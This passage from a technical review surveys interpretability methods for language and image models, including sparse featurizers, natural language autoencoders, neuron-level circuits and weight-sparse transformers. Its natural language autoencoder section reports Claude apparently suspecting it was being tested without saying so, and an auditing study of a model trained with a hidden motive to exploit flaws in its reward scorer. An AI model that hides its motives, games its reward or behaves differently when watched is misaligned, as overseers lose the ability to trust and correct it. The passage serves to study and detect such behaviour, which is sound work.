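- The Grassmannian version selects blocks in the same way, but the directions within a block are perpendicular and the encoder reuses the decoder's directions.
- The Group Lasso version penalizes the norms and subtracts a learned threshold from each. With a threshold of 1, a block at (3, 4) shrinks to (2.4, 3.2), so its norm falls from 5 to 4. A block whose norm is below 1 becomes zero.

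Selecting blocks takes fewer bits than selecting directions individually. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 directions and the code sends 32 coefficients per token. An SAE can use any 32 latents, and specifying which ones takes about 330 bits. If the same directions form 4,096 blocks of four, specifying the 8 active blocks takes about 81 bits, and the code still sends 32 coefficients. The saving depends on grouping directions that are active together. If a token uses one direction from each of 32 blocks, specifying those blocks takes about 266 bits, and the code has to send 128 coefficients.

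### Results on synthetic manifolds and images

Fel and colleagues tested their featurizers on sums of known manifolds. They placed 128 factors in a 128-dimensional space, half of them line segments and half curved shapes such as circles and spheres, and added four at a time. For each factor, they found the block whose activity best predicted its presence, then measured how much of the factor's variance that block reconstructed. The three versions scored 0.93 to 0.97, close to the ceiling of 0.99. A TopK SAE scored about 0.53, even though the test counted as many of its latents as the factor had dimensions.

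They then trained 288 featurizers on DINOv3, an image model from Meta, and measured description length, counting both the dictionary and the remaining error. Descriptions from the Grassmannian version were shortest with blocks of two to four directions, and those from the Vanilla version were shortest with blocks of one to three, so single directions were sometimes best. Fel and colleagues say the differences near the best size are small, and they trust only the general finding that blocks shorten the description.

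They also conclude that visual concepts have about three dimensions on average, because even blocks with 16 directions had an average *stable rank* near 3. Stable rank gives little weight to a direction that varies much less than the strongest one. The effective rank, which they also measured, was about 10 for the same Vanilla and Grassmannian blocks.

The best examples come from concepts with a known geometry. In InceptionV1, an older image model, each individual neuron or SAE latent responded to curves in a narrow range of angles, while one block represented curves at every angle. Fel and colleagues searched DINOv3 for blocks that varied with the lighting in computer-generated scenes and found one whose norm followed the amount of sunlight on 12 different objects.

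### Tests of the block prior

The synthetic test favours blocks, but Fel and colleagues generated its data to match their own method's assumption, by adding together a few independent manifolds without noise. High scores therefore can't show that real activations have this structure. The test is still useful because a method can fail even on data that match its assumptions, as most of the SAEs did in experiments by Korznikov and colleagues.

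In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) ran a similar test on the Grassmannian version and got weaker results. They also grouped an SAE's latents after training, based on which ones fired together. The table shows the average share of a feature's variance that each method recovered.

| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
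| SAE, best grouping after training | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping the latents closed about 70 percent of the gap when features were independent and 56 percent when they were correlated. Grouping therefore gives an ordinary SAE much of the advantage of blocks, as the work on finding groups of latents suggested.

The block-sparse featurizer had nearly ideal settings, with the right number of active blocks, twice as many blocks as features, and enough directions in each block. Some features still split between two blocks, which usually captured perpendicular parts of the same manifold. The features that split varied with the random seed. Changing the number of blocks didn't help, and allowing more active blocks made the splitting worse. With eight active blocks instead of the true four, every feature split. Block-sparse featurizers are evidently as sensitive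 to the number of active units as SAEs are.

Blocks can also merge features. A block with three directions has room for three unrelated features that need one direction each, and Jerpelea and Ananthram saw this happen. They tried using blocks of different sizes in the featurizer, but large blocks tended to have larger norms, so the featurizer selected them too often. When they corrected for size, it selected small blocks too often.

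They had more success with a new selection rule, *Tournament Top-K*, which goes through blocks from strongest to weakest and skips any that overlaps too much with one already chosen. If two blocks come to overlap heavily, the one that has won more often permanently excludes the other. On the correlated data, this raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77 to 90 percent. In brief experiments with ordinary selection on the image models DINOv3 and CLIP, most features still split across several blocks.

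*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) uses human labels to keep each concept in one group. It initializes each group from the parts of photographs that contain one kind of object, then trains the groups to detect and reconstruct the labelled objects. GPT models that weren't told which method they were judging compared pairs of images that strongly activated the same group. They found a specific shared meaning in 93 percent of pairs, compared with 68 percent for Vanilla blocks trained with the same labels but without this initialization.

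This result is unsurprising, because groups built from labelled objects should respond to objects. A more informative test left some categories out of the guidance. For those categories, the best single group detected 66 percent of the image crops containing the object, compared with 59 percent for the Vanilla blocks. The block prior alone evidently doesn't determine how readable the groups are, since two featurizers that share it can differ a lot.

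### Related methods in language models

The results described so far for block-sparse featurizers come from synthetic data or image models. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would be the wrong prior for language, which has structure over time that blocks don't capture. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports blocks for language, vision and task progress in models that control robots, but these are a special case. Two other groups have tested related methods on ordinary language models.

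Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, first prove that SAEs sometimes have to split features. Suppose a feature needs $d$ dimensions, but the SAE can use only $k$ latents for it at a time, with $k$ less than $d$. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$, the number of latents must grow at least in proportion to

$$(1/\varepsilon)^{(d-k)/k}.$$

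With one active latent, halving the error doubles this minimum for a two-dimensional feature and quadruples it for a three-dimensional one. If the SAE can use $d$ latents at once, $d$ latents are enough. Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that the L1 penalty still rewards extra latents in that case, as the earlier calculation showed for a circle, but their proof doesn't cover TopK.

Their subspace-aware SAE selects a few groups of directions per token. A penalty discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need, so the groups can differ in size. In Mistral 7B, 8 of these groups responded to the names of months, compared with 77 latents in an ordinary SAE. The two main groups provided 67 percent of the groups' activity on those words, while the 12 main latents provided 28 percent of the latents' activity. One of the two main groups represented all twelve months in order around a ring.

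On GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the groups showed less absorption than SAE latents. With a matched budget on GPT-2, the groups also needed fewer numbers to predict the members of a concept family, but their reconstruction was worse. The lower absorption may partly follow from the design, since one group can contain the directions for both "starts with S" and "short" and be active in either case. The evidence on weekdays also suggested that a whole ring may not always be the best unit.

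*Bilinear autoencoders* change what a single latent can detect. An ordinary latent reads an activation along one direction, whereas a latent in the version by Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, is a weighted sum of squared readings:

$$z = \lambda_1 (v_1 \cdot x)^2 + \lambda_2 (v_2 \cdot x)^2 + \dots$$

The squared coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1 add up to 1, so one latent that adds these squares can respond equally to every day of the week. A latent with a negative weight can respond to one property only when another is absent. Squaring also gives $x$ and $-x$ the same value, so one latent could replace an opposite pair like those for sentence position, but its value alone wouldn't distinguish early from late.

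This method still has a sparsity penalty, but applies it to each latent across many tokens. The penalty is low if a latent stays near a learned constant on most tokens and departs from it on a few. It doesn't directly limit how many latents are active on one token, so it encourages rare features rather than a low L0.

In experiments on language models, latents that combined several squares gave more accurate reconstructions than latents with only one. Versions with different constraints learned different dictionaries that covered the same subspace, much as different SAEs divided the same manifolds differently. In Alibaba's open model Qwen 3.5, one latent responded to years and another to words related to the United States. Dooms and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so we can't tell from them how many latents are this clear.

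### Describing activations in English

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replaced the sparse code with text. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) has two parts, each starting as a copy of the language model under study. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English, and the *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation. The reconstructor receives only the text, so it can reconstruct the activation accurately only if the text contains the necessary information.

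Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of many text snippets. The verbalizer learns to produce each summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After this stage the NLA explains about 30 to 40 percent of the variance.
2. The verbalizer then writes its own descriptions. Reinforcement learning makes a description more likely if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it, while the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. The finished NLAs explain 60 to 80 percent of the variance.

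The length limit does little to keep the text simple. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 500 tokens can carry up to 7,800 bits, more than the 5,376 bits of a raw GPT-2 activation. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

The readable style comes from the summaries and from a penalty that keeps the verbalizer close to its starting behaviour. Together they act as the prior, favouring descriptions that resemble a summary of the text. This suits topics and intentions, but it may work much less well for the loop counter in Lewis Smith's example, which a summary would rarely mention.

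### What the descriptions revealed

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

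Another experiment gives better evidence that the text can capture something the model uses. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the descriptions only to replace the reward for even numbers with a penalty. Adding the resulting difference in activations at a single token made odd answers much more common.

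NLAs also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions mentioned the other language well before the model used it, which suggested that the model had guessed the user's native language. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated only the question into English.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports how often the descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested. They did so in 16 percent of cases in a test of destructive coding, where Claude never mentioned a suspicion. The figure was 26 percent for problems from a popular coding benchmark and below 1 percent for ordinary use. The researchers counted a conversation if any one of 50 sampled descriptions suggested suspicion, so these figures are better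 for comparing tests than as literal rates.

In another test, an AI auditor had to discover the hidden motive of a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. With an NLA, and without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent with other tools. SAE latents revealed separate habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the motive that linked them. Unlike a list of active latents, a sentence can state how two concepts are related.

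The verbalizer in this test began as a copy of the model being investigated, which had been trained on documents about the flaws. It could therefore have supplied the motive from its own knowledge instead of reading it from the activation. Its explanation would still help an auditor, but it would be weaker evidence about what the activation contained.

### When the text goes beyond the activation

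NLA descriptions often include false details. One description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Given a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims which recurred at several tokens were more often true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether an individual claim was true.

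Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training allows such errors because it rewards text that identifies an activation, whether or not the text is true. For example, if the verbalizer always names the same king when a passage concerns a certain dynasty, the reconstructor can learn that the name stands for the dynasty. The false detail then helps it rebuild the activation.

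Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse each time, so most of the information isn't in the exact wording. But the king's name would survive all of these changes, so the test can't rule out false claims that work as labels.

Later work suggests that the problem comes from the training objective. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that reconstruction checks only whether a description contains enough information to regenerate the activation, and reports that two natural changes to the training did not fix this. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that standard training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente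 and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims, but the two results may differ because the studies used different models and measures.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* also proposes a remedy called Flow-NLA. The standard reward depends on a single reconstructed activation, so it can miss differences between descriptions. For example, one description might fit activations that are always −1 or 1, and another might fit a bell curve with the same average and variance. The best single guess is 0 for both, and the average squared error is the same. Flow-NLA rewards a description for predicting the whole range of activations that fit it. On three families of open models, Flow-NLA kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

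Readers can check claims about the text against the text, but they can't check claims about what the model is thinking this way, and those are the claims that matter most for safety. In the rhyme and reward experiments, the researchers tested such claims by changing the model's activations; without a test of this kind, even a fluent description is a hypothesis.

### How much sparsity remains

| Approach | What it favours | Sparsity that remains | Tests on language models |
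|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | Latents that are cheap to send separately | A moderate L0 | A calculation for GPT-2 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | A few small subspaces, with any position inside them | Few active blocks | None of those described here |
| Subspace-aware SAE | A few subspaces of different sizes | Few active groups | GPT-2 and Mistral 7B |
| Bilinear autoencoder | Concepts that squared readings can detect | Latents that stand out on few tokens | Several, including Qwen 3.5 |
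| Natural language autoencoder | What a summary of the text would mention | No explicit requirement | Claude and several open models |

Most of these methods assume that only a few things out of many are active, but they differ in what they count. Their results can't confirm that models are sparse, because every method except the NLA imposes some form of sparsity.

An NLA could provide a more independent test. Its descriptions usually mention a handful of themes, which resembles a short list of concepts drawn from a very large stock. But it learned from summaries with the same form, so it would probably list only a few themes even if the activation contained hundreds of other things. The 20 to 40 percent of variance that NLAs leave unexplained could include many of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that active SAE latents generally supported the descriptions, but the latents often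 stood for broad concepts, which could support a false detail as easily as a true one.

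## Looking for sparsity in neurons, weights and mechanisms

SAEs and most of their alternatives fit a second model to a network's activations and apply the sparsity constraint to that second model. This constraint can hide how the network computes something. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with *transcoders*, sparse networks trained to approximate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. In an artificial network with known logic, transcoders that could write to several later layers turned chains of steps into sums of single steps. For example, if a network works out the state from a city and then the capital from the state, such a transcoder could learn to go straight from the city to the capital, which gives the right answer but loses the intermediate step.

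An alternative is to look for sparsity in the network's own computation. Researchers have counted the neurons a model needs for each token, split its weights into mechanisms it uses only occasionally, and trained models with few connections.

### Neurons as ready-made units

Each layer of a language model contains an *MLP block*. One matrix turns the activation into thousands of numbers, a nonlinear function changes each number separately, and a second matrix turns the results into an update to the activation. The numbers in the middle are the block's *neurons*. Because the nonlinear function acts on them one at a time, rotating their axes would change the computation, so neurons lack the rotational freedom that made a sparsity prior necessary for activations in general. They can still be hard to interpret. When Bricken and colleagues had a person rate neurons for interpretability in 2023,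 the median neuron scored 0 out of 14.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons with SAEs disadvantaged neurons by using the block's output, where the second matrix has already mixed them. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as whether the model continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". They estimated how much each unit affected the choice, kept the units with the largest effects, and replaced all the others with their average values. Neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the block's output values. With a better estimate of the effects, about 200 neurons almost fully reproduced the model's preference, which makes neuron circuits about as small as SAE circuits.

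The 200 neurons are a tiny fraction of the model's roughly 459,000, but the test measures only what distinguishes "are" from "is". Neurons that make a verb more likely affect both words equally, so the circuit can leave them out. The circuit therefore explains only one of the many distinctions involved in a whole prediction.

### How many neurons a model needs

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, studied a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. On each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts. Setting the other 92.2 percent to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent.

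This result is better evidence for sparse computation than the low L0 of an SAE, because nobody trained the model or a second tool to produce it. If the activity were dense, with activations following a bell curve, the strongest 7.8 percent would account for only about 38 percent of the total squared activity, and deleting the rest would probably do much more damage.

However, every token also passes through a shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left intact. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted the shared expert too, and the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8 to about 18 percent. Ranking all the neurons together lowered this share to 12 percent for the same rise in loss.

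The same post measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed if its loss could rise by 2.9 percent. Within each family of models without experts, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to 286,000. A person would therefore have about twenty times as many neurons to read in the largest model, even though it is proportionally sparser.

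The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens the router sends them, and those tokens may already have something in common. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with k-means instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Sorting the tokens therefore produced much of the selectivity. So far, inneratom-ai hasn't repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

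### Describing what a neuron does

Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier components made each neuron fire and which later ones used its output. They grouped these circuits into roles. Most neurons had only one role, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, though some responded to unrelated things.

AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Another test deleted a neuron and filled in the values that its description predicted at high activations. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that the method could have repaired. The descriptions also helped the agents write texts that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

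The third result is impressive, because a vague description would be unlikely to produce a record activation. The 95 percent figure is weaker evidence, because random passages are easy to reject. The label "ships" could pass for a neuron that responds only to the *Titanic*, since few random passages mention ships. Accuracy on a balanced test is also a poor guide to how well the judge detects rare events. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5 percent of the time, the judge would raise about 50 false alarms for every correct detection.

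The descriptions mostly concern strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron has most of its influence when its value is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, which excludes the middle 94 percent of its values. Their deletion experiment partly justifies the focus on strong activations, because removing all the weak ones at once raised the loss only slightly. But loss is an average over many tokens, so a small rise can hide serious errors on a few of them.

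### Was the evidence for superposition misread?

In October 2026, a month before that study appeared, its co-author Cammarata proposed a broader hypothesis. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers abandoned neurons because they misread a few early examples. In one of the best known, from the image model InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah found this circuit in 2019 and took it as a sign that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

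InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements in network design, and found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions covering a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, while the larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons forced networks to mix unrelated concepts, the smallest versions should have been the hardest to interpret.

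A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata's essay treats each sign as a separate *pole*. Cammarata roughly estimates that 90 percent of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata thinks most of the apparent mixtures come from *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and extends to neighbouring patterns during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

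The retrained vision models are good evidence that mixed neurons aren't inevitable, but they don't refute superposition in general. Each MLP block in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, and each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to an activation with 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 of those vectors can be perpendicular to each other. Even if every neuron had its own clear meaning, the block would add more features than the activation has dimensions, so the activation would still hold them in superposition.

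*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components gave a more complete and understandable explanation of AlexNet, an early image model, than its neurons did. Cammarata's argument about older network designs might account for this, but we can't tell from AlexNet alone.

### What counts as one thing

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single concept. For example, one neuron responds to the *Titanic* at high activations, and also to other voyages and to steam engines at lower ones. This resembles the graded categories that Rosch described, with the *Titanic* as the most typical member. A neuron that looks like a *Titanic* detector at a high threshold may therefore look like a mixture at a low one.

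The "do it yourself" neuron poses a different problem. Its responses make sense to someone who has watched it develop, but someone who sees only the finished neuron could reasonably conclude that it does two unrelated things. Knowing why a network grouped things together makes the grouping less arbitrary, but the label still has to be just as long.

The answer can also depend on whether one looks at what makes a neuron fire or at its effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An existing automatic description of when the neuron fires didn't include "John".

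Shone and Dunlap report that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a fairly lenient test of monosemanticity, because a neuron can pass it while contributing unrelated concepts in different texts. But it may be the more relevant test for predicting a neuron's effect on a given token.

Results could also change with the texts that researchers use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) suggests testing neuron descriptions on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, system prompts, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Safety researchers want to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen, so accuracy on ordinary text matters less to them. testingthewaters also proposes checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading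 the prompt does, a check that a description like "fires on text about ships" might well fail.

### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

The neuron is a convenient unit of analysis, but a model may spread one piece of computation over many neurons. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of the fact that the sky is blue, which a network may store across several neurons in different layers and need only on some inputs. Their method, *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, searches the weights for such mechanisms.

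The method treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and splits it into components, each a list of the same length. Training aims for three properties:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- On any input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output. The method estimates how much each component matters, runs the network with only the most important ones, and trains them to match the original output.
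- Each component is simple, which means that it uses few directions in few layers.

Together, these aims favour a short description of the mechanisms used on each input. Sparsity is still part of the prior, but it now applies to these mechanisms rather than to the activations they produce. Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms in three toy networks, including one that computed more functions than it had neurons.

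Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a successor to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. To save memory, they split each weight matrix separately:

$$W = u_1v_1^\top + u_2v_2^\top + \dots + \Delta.$$

Each *subcomponent* $u_cv_c^\top$ reads the activation along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. The matrix $\Delta$ is the part of the weight matrix that the subcomponents don't capture, and training keeps it small. There can be more subcomponents than the weight matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

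A second network estimates an importance between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each token. If the importance is 0, turning the subcomponent partly or fully off should not change the model's output. Training tests this for all the subcomponents at once, in two ways. One test turns the unimportant ones on by random amounts, and the other searches for the amounts that change the output most. One penalty keeps total importance low, and another discourages subcomponents that are important on many tokens.

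The search for damaging combinations prevents a kind of splitting that an SAE would permit. Suppose a model has one mechanism $M$ for all dogs, and a decomposition contains a copy of $M$ for labradors, another copy for poodles, and a correction of $-M$. The three add up to $M$. On a labrador, the first copy alone gives the right output, so the decomposition could mark the other two as unimportant. But turning on the poodle copy without the correction doubles the output, so the decomposition fails the test, and training pushes it towards a single mechanism for dogs.

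### How well the decomposition worked

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 weight matrices, leaving out the ones that convert tokens to activations and activations to predictions. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, a token needed 205 subcomponents, about 2 percent of those in use. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different subcomponents turned on. Its last column gives the share of the original training the model needed to reach the same loss.

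| What is turned on | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The subcomponents together nearly reproduce the model, but the short list for each token reproduces it much less closely. The result still compares well with the 10 percent that the GPT-4 SAE reached on the same measure, because that SAE replaced the activations at only one layer. The percentages are only loosely comparable, since the two models differ so much in size.

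The importance estimates also fail when tested by searching for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents. Disagreement with the original model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Some of these subcomponents evidently do matter in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search wouldn't be desirable, but it isn't clear how much resistance is enough.

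Their evidence on splitting is more encouraging. They trained versions with half, one, two and four times the original number of available subcomponents. By a stricter count, each version used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them, while transcoders used nearly all their latents at every size. The steady count might still reflect the penalties as much as the model. In some decompositions, a subcomponent seemed to perform two unrelated computations, depending on whether its reading was positive or negative, so a method that avoids splitting can still merge unrelated computations.

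The method found dense mechanisms even though its prior favours rarely used ones. Two subcomponents in the second layer were important on 96.7 and 99.8 percent of tokens. Together they make the model attend to recent tokens across several attention heads, and removing one sharply reduced that attention. Like the position latents that Sun and colleagues found, this mechanism is almost always active but easy to describe.

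### Training with few connections

Researchers can build sparsity into a model instead of searching for it in an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI in which most weights are exactly zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, gradually reducing the number kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has only a few input and output connections, so the model has few connections available for spreading a concept over many neurons.

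The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks in Python code. For each task, they deleted as many units as possible, by fixing each one at its average value, while keeping the loss below a target. The circuits that remained in the weight-sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One circuit with only 12 units and 9 connections determines whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. An early neuron detects opening quotation marks of either kind. Another neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

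A circuit for closing nested lists relies on how strongly a unit fires. The model detects opening brackets and averages the detections over the text so far, so a higher average indicates deeper nesting. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is strong evidence that they had understood the mechanism, and they couldn't have predicted the mistake just from knowing which units were on or off.

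Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Increasing its total size while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match the most capable models. On harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions.

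Most of the remaining connections are also hard to understand individually. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked a language model to write a short description of when each of a sample of nonzero weights matters. They then deleted each weight and tested its description on new text. A description passed only if restoring the weight where the description applied reliably undid most of the damage, and restoring it elsewhere did little. About 15 percent of weights passed in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, and 9.6 percent in a second sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two ordinary models. Sparse training clearly helps, but at least 85 percent of the nonzero weights still failed this test.

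Deleting weights from a finished model may not have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that this made an image model's weights fall into more separate groups, but the circuits for recognizing each class of object got no smaller and shared as many parts with each other as before. OpenAI's simpler circuits probably depend on training under the sparsity constraint.

### Circuits that the original model doesn't use

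A small circuit that performs a task may not be the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI experiments and mostly confirmed that sparse models give smaller circuits. One task was to complete a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. Drori changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, which makes no sense as English. The pruning method still found a circuit that gave these answers with more than 95 percent accuracy, using about 30 units where the real task needed about 10.

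Another task used sentences with two names of opposite gender, where the right pronoun matched the first name. A circuit can also get these right by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. This shortcut fails when both names have the same gender, but the original model was still right on 81 percent of such sentences. Many of the circuits that pruning found were almost always wrong on them, so those circuits can't have captured what the model was doing. Drori concludes that the pruning method is at fault and that the results are little evidence on whether training with sparse weights is a good idea.

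Someone who works on parameter decomposition commented on Drori's post that recent neuron research might have the same problem, though they hadn't checked. With enough units to delete, one can choose deletions whose errors cancel and leave almost any desired output. This worry applies less to the neuron experiments described here, because Tigges and colleagues deleted the weakest activations regardless of the effect on the loss, and Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated effects without optimizing the final set. Unlike parameter decomposition, though, neither procedure tests whether deleting other combinations of those neurons would change the output.

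### What the three approaches imply about SAEs

The approaches differ in how much they could tell us if ordinary models weren't sparse at all.

| Approach | How sparsity enters | What a dense ordinary model would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Counting neurons | Measured after training | A large rise in loss when weak activations are gone |
| Parameter decomposition | Sought by the training objective | Poor predictions, or many mechanisms per token |
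| Weight-sparse transformers | Trained into a new model | Nothing different, since the method doesn't start from it |

Counting neurons is the only one of these methods that doesn't reward sparsity during training, so it gives the most independent evidence that models compute sparsely. It also challenges SAEs most directly, because if a circuit of neurons is as small as one made of latents, an SAE for an MLP block adds reconstruction error without making the circuit smaller. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but needed no training or labels. SAEs are easier to justify for the activations that pass between layers, which have no neurons and may contain many overlapping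 features.

Parameter decomposition shares the SAE's main weakness, which is that a poor result could mean either that the model is dense or that training failed. But it suggests that splitting isn't inevitable when optimizing for few active parts. An SAE can add narrow latents freely because inactive latents don't have to correspond to anything in the model. Subcomponents have to add up to the model's weights and remain harmless when turned back on, which removes most of that freedom.

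Weight-sparse models show that a low L0 isn't the only way to get readable units, though they can't show that ordinary models are sparse. Gao and colleagues found that making the weights sparser also made activations sparser, and allowed more units to be active at once before their meanings became mixed. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* attributes the method's appeal to its guarantee that few units interact, which rarely active latents don't provide.

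Gao and colleagues also trained weight-sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two at each layer. A bridge is a kind of SAE, but its latents are the sparse model's own units, so they have to help compute the next layer as well as reconstruct the current one. Changing the sparse model's unit for quotation marks and translating the change across made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second edit, meant to make it end a line of code with a colon, worked less well. If an ordinary SAE trained on the same activations found the same units, the agreement would be better evidence for those units than a low L0, because the two methods impose sparsity in different places.
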